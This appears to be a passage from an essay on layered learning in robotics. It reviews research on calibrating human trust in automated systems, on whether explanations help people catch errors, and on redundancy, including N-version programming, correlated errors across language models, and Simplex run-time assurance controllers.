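In this argument, confidence and trust go together, but one can exist without the other because confidence depends on the test evidence and trust depends on the person. *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is what the person then does. Trust and reliance usually go together, but someone may trust an autopilot and not have time to switch it on.

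Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. A design that only raises trust would have helped in the mills but not on the ship, where the crew already trusted the system too much.

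Lange and colleagues warned of this danger, describing both *complacency*, in which an operator fails to notice that automation has gone wrong, and *automation bias*, in which an operator follows its recommendations blindly or does nothing until prompted. Even a good component does not guarantee that the person using it will make a good decision. They cited a 1984 study of a program for diagnosing intellectual deterioration, which consistently did better than clinicians on its own, but accuracy fell when clinicians applied its results themselves.

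But a trusting disposition does not always make people careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency toward complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%.

Two more of Lee and See's terms matter for a layered system. Trust has good *resolution* if it changes noticeably when ability does. An operator's trust has poor resolution if it is much the same for a layer that fails once in 100 runs as for one that fails once in ten. Trust has high *functional specificity* if it follows the ability of each part separately. Gaining trust "at each layer" requires functional specificity, because a commander with only one general impression of the system cannot act on separate test records.

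### One verdict for several parts

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people judge the parts of a system separately. Thirty-six participants flew a simulated drone mission while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. One aid was more reliable than the other. The participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one impression of the system's reliability, rather than judge each aid separately.

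The experiment was small, and flying the drone may have left participants little attention for comparing the aids. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, still called the question unresolved. In their example, a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails may lose trust in that function alone or in the car's other automated functions as well.

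If commanders judge the system as a whole, a good record in one layer will lead them to trust a weak layer too much, and failures in the weak layer will make them trust the good layer too little.

Judging each layer completely separately would also be wrong, because layers depend on one another, unlike Keller and Rice's aids, which worked independently. In Lange's naval example, a commander who sees the classifier mistake a fishing boat for a threat should also doubt any patrol plan based on that classification, though the steering may work as well as before. To adjust trust correctly, the commander would have to know which layers depend on which.

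### Trust can change without new evidence

People also adjust their trust after very few observations. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated their trust in a robot during construction-style tasks. Their average score rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after one successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after one scripted failure. The robot showed a glad expression when it succeeded, which may explain some of the rise. It apologised after the failure. Trust then largely recovered in the delivery task and partly recovered in a second task, although an apology is no evidence that the robot will do better next time.

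Ratings may not reflect what people would do, so Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people bet money in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. Participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet on either its next attempt or a coin toss. Some kinds of failure lowered the robot's perceived reliability more than others, and later successes restored it. A success immediately after a failure had the same effect as a success with no failure before it, even though the robot that had just failed had the worse record.

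An explanation can also help restore trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help at once when asked. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but it recovered better over time when the robot did. This is close to Lange's case of a vehicle that does something sensible which its commander didn't expect. The study measured whether trust recovered, but a commander also has to recognise when the robot's reason is bad.

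In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people reported that visual feedback helped them understand a robot's plan better than sound did, and that they trusted the robot more when it used visuals (p = 0.001 for both). These results are self-reported, and people who feel they understand a plan may still miss a fault in it.

### Asking a soccer player for its reasons

People might have better grounds for trusting the system if they could see why it acts as it does. In *Layered Disclosure*, Riley, Stone and Veloso (2001) built players that could report the specific reasons for their actions. The designer arranges this information in levels, from general to specific, and includes internal state that the player carries from one moment to the next. An observer can ask for any level during a game or afterwards. For instance, a player might report at a general level that it is passing to the right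 wing, and at a more detailed level it might give the pass evaluator's score for that pass.

The "layers" here are levels of detail, which a player written entirely by hand could also have. But layered learning makes them easier to provide, because people chose what each layer's output means. A monolithic network may have no internal value that means "this pass will probably succeed".

Riley and colleagues credit the technique with an important role in developing their winning team of 1999, but this is the developers' own judgement. They also knew what to ask and had time to replay matches, while a commander may have neither advantage.

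An accurate report of a layer's output can still mislead. The pass evaluator's confidence scores were too high, so an observer who read them as probabilities would have trusted many passes too much.

### Do visible steps help people catch mistakes?

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment on fact-checking, although it involved neither robots nor layered learning. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, asked 233 people to judge ten claims with the help of an AI system. The system split each claim into three simpler statements, looked up documents on each statement, judged all three statements, and combined the results into a verdict. Its verdicts were wrong for three of the ten claims, and for each of those three, at least one intermediate answer was also visibly wrong.

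In the study by He and colleagues, people were divided into four groups. They first judged each claim themselves, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct. The first two columns are averages of the published results for each claim.

| What people saw and did | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
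| Saw only the AI's verdict | 86 | 34 | 71 |
| Saw the verdict and its steps | 86 | 24 | 67 |
| Judged each step first, then saw the AI's verdict and steps | 80 | 34 | 66 |
| Did the same and rated every document | 74 | 32 | 62 |

Showing the steps made no difference when the AI was right and made people do worse when it was wrong. People whose first answer was correct kept it against wrong advice 47% of the time on average when shown the steps, compared with 73% without them. He and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. A verdict with three supporting steps may look more thorough. It is less clear whether the steps affected overall agreement with the AI, which rose only from 80% to 83%. The paper reports this rise as significant in its text but not in its table of comparisons.

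Making people judge each step themselves removed this extra over-reliance, but they then rejected more good advice. Averaged over the three misleading claims, checking in steps did no better than the simple method, although He and colleagues say it can do better when the advice is misleading. Checking in steps raised accuracy from 9% to 26% on one claim and lowered it from 33% to 15% on another. Also asking people to rate the documents increased their mental load and produced the lowest accuracy.

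Of the people who had to judge each step, the half who judged the steps more accurately got 70% of the final answers right, compared with 58% for the other half. Careful people probably do better at both tasks, though, so judging the steps well may not be what helped them. People who saw only the verdict also got at least 70% right.

The four groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, even though they relied on it differently, so a study that used only questionnaires would have missed the over-reliance. The exact figures may not carry over to other systems, because the experiment used only three misleading claims and language models that were current in January 2024. It still shows that visible intermediate answers can make people worse at rejecting bad advice, even when one of those answers is wrong.

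### Preferring an explanation and learning from it

A commander also needs to predict what a system will do next. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot that talks to groups of people. The robot chooses whether to address one person or everyone, and whether to ask a question, answer one or make another kind of remark. One version of the program makes these choices in stages, while a flat version chooses the whole combination at once. The researchers fitted decision trees to imitate each version's choices and used the trees to explain them.

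Twenty people watched video clips of the robot online. When they compared explanations of the same action, they chose the staged version's 45 times out of 80 and the flat version's 23 times (p = .014). They called both equally good seven times and rejected both five times. On a standard scale of satisfaction with explanations, the staged version averaged 3.59 and the flat version 3.34, a difference that was not statistically significant.

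People predicted the robot's behaviour no better with either kind of explanation than with none. Each person saw only two clips with each kind of explanation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several replies were often reasonable. Even so, people's preference for an explanation is a poor guide to whether they learned anything useful from it.

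### Better results from choosing vehicles

Experiments closer to Lange's subject offer more encouraging evidence. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose which uninhabited vehicle should carry out a mission, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. They were better at accepting its correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice when they could see more about how it made its calculations. Information about its confidence did not help. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment with 73 students on a similar task, puts the average difference in the same team's earlier comparisons of high and low transparency at 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43), a small to medium effect.

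*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports a similar contrast in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. People followed an imperfect aid more often, and performed better, when the instructions told them which features of the situation the aid used. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence with each recommendation brought no benefit.

More information can also raise trust without improving decisions. In another vehicle-management experiment, described in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people given more information worked faster and reported higher trust. But the information improved their decisions only when the system also recommended what to do.

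These aids were not built from learned layers, so the results apply to layered learning only by analogy. They suggest why the fact-checkers got so little from the AI's steps. In the vehicle and ship tasks, people learned what the aid took into account and could compare that with the situation they faced. The fact-checkers mainly saw more of the AI's conclusions. For a layered system, it may be more useful to tell the commander that the target classifier does not use a ship's speed than to show the classifier's confidence score.

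The right amount of detail may also depend on what has gone wrong. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had people fill a shelf together with a robot that sometimes failed and explained why. Whether people could resolve a failure depended on both its type and the level of explanation.

### Faults that no single layer shows

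Even with information about each layer, people may miss a fault that arises between layers. In *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues make a similar argument about AI agents that plan and use tools over many steps. They argue that current methods explain a single model's output but not how a failure develops as components interact.

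This is a position paper, but the kitchen robot that stalled after an earlier skill left a drawer open provides an example. A display of each skill's goal and progress would have shown that one skill had finished and the next was stuck, but not that the open drawer was the cause.

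## How does layering compare with redundancy as a source of robustness?

A commander who notices that one layer is failing can do little about it unless something else can do that layer's job. Engineers usually prepare for this with *redundancy*, building more than one part for the same job so that the system survives the loss of any one. Layering alone doesn't provide this backup. If a robot has to get up, walk to a ball and kick it, kicking well can't make up for a failure to stand.

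Reliability engineers say that these layers are in *series*, because the task fails if any of them does. Parts are in *parallel* if the task fails only when all of them do. For *n* parts that fail independently with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

series: probability of failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

parallel: probability of failure = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Layering adds parts in series, which can only raise the probability of failure, while redundancy adds them in parallel, which can only lower it. A stack of layers may still be more reliable than a monolithic policy, because smaller tasks are easier to learn well and each layer is therefore less likely to fail. But the stack has no backup for a layer that does fail.

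A backup may be a copy of the main part or something built differently. Two identical pumps are unlikely to wear out in the same week, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs. *Dissimilar redundancy*, also called unlike redundancy, therefore uses two or more differently built subsystems for one job.

In the conclusion of their 2013 paper, Lange and colleagues almost certainly meant that designers can also build unlike redundancy inside a layered system, by giving a layer two different versions. After praising layered learning, they write, "Unlike redundancy, it can also be developed within the layered learning structure." Read as a contrast between layered learning and redundancy, the sentence makes little sense, because layered learning would then be developed inside itself. Just before the conclusion, they also discuss "unlike redundancy of complete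 subsystems" as a strategy similar to their own.

Dividing a system into layers only creates places where a backup could go. Someone still has to build the backup, and the system has to detect when the main version fails and switch over in time.

### Backing up each layer or the whole stack

If three layers each fail independently in 2% of runs, all three work in 94.1% of runs (0.98³), so the system fails in the other 5.9%.

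The designer could build a second complete system that takes over whenever the first one fails. If the two fail independently and the switch always works, both fail in 0.35% of runs (0.0588²). The designer could instead build a second version of each layer. Both versions of a layer then fail in 0.04% of runs (0.02²), and at least one of the three pairs fails in 0.12%.

Backing up each skill separately works better than duplicating the whole system because the robot can combine the parts that work. With two complete systems, a bad walk in one and a bad kick in the other ruin the run, even though the robot has a working version of every skill.

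These figures leave out *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause makes several redundant parts fail together. A simple way to include it is to assume that a share β of each version's failures also disables its backup, while the rest are independent:

probability that both versions fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 10% and *p* at 2%, a pair fails in about 0.23% of runs (0.2% + 0.03%), and at least one of the three pairs fails in 0.70%. Two complete systems fail together in 0.87%. Imperfect fault detection raises the failure rate by about as much, as the last column of the table shows.

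| Arrangement | Independent failures, perfect switching | 10% of failures have a common cause | 10% of failures go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of everything | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Two complete systems | 0.35% | 0.87% | 0.90% |
| Two versions of each layer | 0.12% | 0.70% | 0.71% |

Separate backups start with a threefold advantage but lose most of it when a common cause can disable every version of a layer. Adding more versions doesn't restore the advantage, because such a cause would disable them too. If a common cause accounts for 10% of failures, a third version of each layer would lower the total failure rate only from 0.70% to about 0.6%.

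The table also assumes that each layer works equally well with either version of the layers around it. Layered learning makes this doubtful, because each layer helps to train the next. Switching to a backup interceptor during a match could make the pass evaluator's scores wrong, as replacing the interception network may have done for Stone and Veloso. The designer could train and test the upper layers with both versions, but three layers with two versions each make eight stacks to test, whereas two complete systems need only two sets of tests.

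Some systems use voting instead of a separate fault detector. A disagreement between two versions shows that something is wrong but not which version is right, so a system needs at least three to follow the majority. Voting works only if correct versions give the same answer, and when choosing how to behave they often don't. Two good soccer players may choose different passes. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, neither has failed, but averaging their commands would steer the robot into the obstacle.

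### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Redundancy works well in hardware because parts usually wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the same does not automatically hold for software, whose faults come from its design. *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, is meant to make those faults independent too. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the programs vote on each output.

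Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes a set of radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

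Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repetition. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and a program from California failed on all 323, although chance alone would probably have given them no failures in common.

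About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot to check for 180 degrees. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people into the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

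Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that others had also made, which weakens the obvious objection that most of the programmers were students with less than a year's work experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations based on independence may overestimate the benefit of voting, not that voting is useless.

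### Why difficult inputs defeat several versions

A mathematical model had already shown that people can work separately and still produce programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, consider all the programs that a population of programmers might write for a specification. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input *x*. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

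probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be (average of θ)², with no variance term. The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so if some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails 0.5% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but here they do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. A vote among three programs would not help, because the majority is wrong on a hard input half the time. If 60% of programs failed on each hard input, voting would raise the failure rate from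 0.60% to 0.65%.

The remedy is to choose versions whose difficult inputs differ. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. Each method has its own measure of difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and

probability that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

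The covariance is large if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent programs. This is the theoretical case for combining unlike methods. A hand-written walk and a learned walk might make a better pair than two learned walks, even if the hand-written one fails more often, provided that they fail in different situations.

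A designer can rarely calculate how much redundancy will improve reliability. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the quantities in models of coincident failure are hard to estimate, so the models are mainly useful for explaining why failures coincide. Rare coincident failures are also hard to measure directly. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both should fail together about once in 100 million runs. Showing at 95% confidence that they do no worse would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need.

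### Separately trained models make similar mistakes

Machine learning adds another possible common cause, because developers often train their models on similar data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers that 71 language models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. With 349 models and harder questions, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

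Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two good models will be marked as sharing an error if the answer key is wrong. Questions with tempting wrong answers still matter for redundancy, though, because they are the kind of hard input that Eckhardt and Lee described.

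In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much voting helps. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. A single remaining program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. A vote among three raised this to 90%, and a vote among five to 91%. The improvement was less than half of what independent failures would have allowed.

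| Where the three programs came from | Share of the possible improvement that voting achieved |
|---|---|
| The same model | 27% |
| At least two different models | 44% |
| The same programming language | 37% |
| At least two different languages | 44% |

Changing the model's instructions made little difference. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, where a backup would be most useful. The best pair of models solved 97% of problems together, but the stronger of the two solved 98% alone.

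Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, without taking into account how its contents were arranged. Two versions that fail on different test inputs may therefore share a weakness that other inputs would expose. The strongest models in this study failed in less similar ways than the weaker ones, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. The two groups used different tasks and measures, so it is unclear whether better models will make redundancy more or less effective.

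The recent repetition of the 1986 experiment was more favourable to voting. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the anti-missile specification to AI systems that write and run programs. They tried 69 combinations of system, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 opening tests. On a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Even so, voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of all possible trios, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

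Much of the benefit of voting came from removing the failures of one very poor program, which any two better programs could outvote. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single-program failures. The other programs failed about 173 times on average, not far above the 131 for trios.

The remaining failures seem to come almost entirely from one shared mistake. The counts fit a group of about 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. A random trio would include at least two of these programs 31% of the time, and 31% of 419 is almost exactly the average number of failures left after voting. Ron and colleagues traced most faults to two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs drew the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can often contain them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies'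 models and in all three languages.

None of these experiments involved robots, but the simulator is an obvious common cause of failure for robot policies trained in it. The weakness of WisTex United's crudely trained near-goal policy showed up only on real robots, and a second policy trained in the same simulator would probably have shared it. To be different enough from a learned layer, a backup may therefore need a different simulator or real-world data, not just a different learning algorithm.

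### Swapping learners behind a fixed interface

Lange and colleagues base their claim about redundancy on *robust layered learning*, which Richert and Kleinjohann proposed in 2007. In the original method, one layer can feed directly into the training of the next. The robust version places a fixed interface between them, usually defined by the lower layer's states. The upper layer sets a target state, such as "half a step behind the ball, facing the goal", and the lower layer acts to reach it. The upper layer doesn't specify how, so a designer can replace the lower layer's learner without changing much else. The designer can also move a layer to another system with the same interface.

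Lange and colleagues give an example in which a rule-based layer runs the system in familiar situations. When that layer begins to perform poorly in new situations, a more general learning system replaces it. They report no test of this proposal, and its success depends on details they leave open.

To replace a failing layer, the system must first recognise that the layer has begun to perform poorly. A failing learned layer usually keeps issuing commands that look normal, so the system can judge it only by results. Suppose a layer that used to fail in 2% of attempts starts to fail in 20%, and the rule is to replace it after two or more failures in ten attempts. In any ten attempts, the rule would catch the problem only 62% of the time, and it would wrongly replace a healthy layer about 1.6% of the time. A stricter rule would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real faults.

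A failure may also do its damage before the robot can try an alternative. A robot that fails to get up can try another method, but a player that has passed to an opponent can't use a better passing behaviour until it gets the ball back. Redundant layers help most when a failure is obvious immediately and the robot has time to try again.

The interface also limits what the layers can learn from each other. If the upper layer can request only "reach the ball", it cannot request the slower, angled approach that helped the keepaway team. The designer could add the angle of approach, but every replacement must handle each addition, which makes replacements harder to build. Lange and colleagues acknowledge the effort of designing the interfaces. Leaving something useful out of the interface also reduces performance.

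A fixed interface doesn't guarantee that a replacement layer works as well as the original. Two walking layers might both reach the requested position, but one could arrive too unsteady for the kick. The interface would also need to specify the required steadiness, as a contract between layers would.

### A simple controller as the backup

In the example from Lange and colleagues, a more general learner takes over from simple rules when the situation is unfamiliar. The learner may handle such situations better than the rules, but its test record is least informative there. The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, reverses these roles. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple one that engineers have verified takes over when safety is at risk.

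In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha objected to voting among complex versions partly because a team with a finite budget can take less care over each version as it builds more of them. Suppose a program fails 2% of the time, and splitting the same effort among three versions makes each fail 6% of the time. If the failures were independent, a majority vote would fail 1.0% of the time. But voting among Nogueira and colleagues' trios achieved, on average, only 43% of the improvement that independence would give. At that rate, the vote would fail about 3.9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the single program. Sha proposed spending the effort instead on a backup simple enough to verify. He cited the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controls used control laws based on those of the older 747.

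A Simplex system needs three parts besides the complex controller:

- a simple controller that can keep the system safe from a known set of states, the *recoverable region*;
- a monitor that checks whether the system is about to leave that region; and
- a switch that hands control to the simple controller before it does.

Take a robot driving towards a wall, with full braking as its simple controller. At speed *v* and braking rate *a*, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the monitor checks every τ seconds, it must allow for the worst command that the complex controller could give before the next check. If the robot can also accelerate at rate *a*, the monitor has to switch when the distance to the wall, *d*, satisfies

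d ≤ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2a

If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, and is checked every tenth of a second, it could travel 0.21 metres before the next check and would then need 1.21 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at 1.42 metres.

The complex controller's failure rate does not appear in this calculation. The controller could be an untested neural network, and the robot would still stop before the wall if the other parts worked as specified. This is a major advantage over adding a second learned policy, whose value depends on how often both policies fail together. But the guarantee covers only what the monitor checks. A robot that brakes safely in front of every wall may never reach the ball, and a patrol robot that goes to the wrong place without hitting anything will not trigger the switch.

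Aerospace engineers now use the broader term *run-time assurance* for systems that monitor a controller while it operates and intervene when necessary. A well-known example is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls it up. The US Air Force has used it since 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots. This is good evidence that a simple, late intervention can work outside the laboratory, although the controller it overrides is a human pilot.

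For learned controllers, most of the evidence comes from simulation. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), Phan and colleagues added a way to return control to a neural network once the danger had passed, whereas the original architecture had focused on the switch to the simple controller. They also used the network's unsafe commands to retrain it while the system ran. They tested the method on problems including an artificial pancreas and a rover crossing a field of obstacles. The simple controllers kept these systems safe, and retraining made the networks themselves safer.

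Run-time assurance can also change what a controller learns. In a 2022 study, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without it. Some agents that trained with it came to depend on it, and behaved less safely when the researchers switched it off. A designer who counts such an agent and the monitor as separate safeguards overestimates the protection, because the agent relies on the monitor to behave safely. Testing the agent in simulation with the monitor switched off would reveal the problem.

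The braking example also shows how the guarantee can fail. If a sensor reports the wall half a metre farther away than it is, the robot starts braking too late. Both controllers and the monitor may rely on that sensor, making it a common cause of failure. On a slippery floor where braking is half as strong, the robot needs about 2.4 metres to stop and hits the wall even though every program works as written. The engineers' proof that the simple controller is safe holds only for the model of the robot and floor they used.

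The designer can allow for these errors by switching to the simple backup controller earlier, but then it takes over in many situations that the complex controller could have handled. If the allowance is large enough, the backup is in control most of the time.

Simplex also needs a safe action that remains available. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed, which was enough because a stationary train is safe. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. A humanoid in the middle of a kick cannot safely stop, because it will fall. Its backup has to be a skill that can recover its balance from that position, which is much harder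 to verify than a brake.

In a layered system, the upper layers must also handle the switch to the simple controller. If that controller takes over the legs while the planner still commands full speed, the planner may be operating in a situation that its training didn't cover. A Simplex backup at the bottom of a learned stack protects the system from collisions much as Brooks's level 0 protected his robots, but it can't do the higher layers' work.

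### A flaw that every backup shares

A backup for one layer has the same task, inputs and outputs as the version it replaces, so it doesn't help if the designer chose the wrong task or left out an essential input. In Stone and Veloso's method, people divide the problem into tasks before learning starts, and a mistake in that division affects every version of every layer built to fit it.

No learned layer in Stone's soccer player checked whether there was time to kick, and Stone wrote that check by hand. Backup pass evaluators could not have replaced it, because even ten different ones would all have left it out.

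This kind of flaw can reverse the earlier comparison between backing up each layer and backing up the whole system. Suppose that failures are otherwise independent and switching is perfect, but a flaw in the decomposition spoils a further 0.5% of runs. Backups for each layer can't prevent those failures, so the total rises from 0.12% to 0.62%. If the designer instead builds a second complete system with a different decomposition, and its flaw affects different runs, both systems fail in only 0.40% of runs. In this example, the second complete system is the better choice if the flaw spoils more than about one run in 400.

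The same reasoning applies to specifications in N-version programming. According to The Shape of Code, people often suspect that a shared specification causes shared mistakes, but no known published study tests this. Ron and colleagues found one ambiguity in a specification, about how to compare angles near a limit, but it explained far fewer failures than the circle mistake.

One precaution is to compare two specifications before anyone builds from them. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that the two agreed. Similarly, two designers of a layered system could each divide the task into layers, then ask why one included a layer or an input that the other left out. They would have to work separately for this to help. In another project that Knight and Leveson discuss, researchers wrote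 three specifications in different languages, but the same person wrote all three, so a misunderstanding could have passed into each of them.
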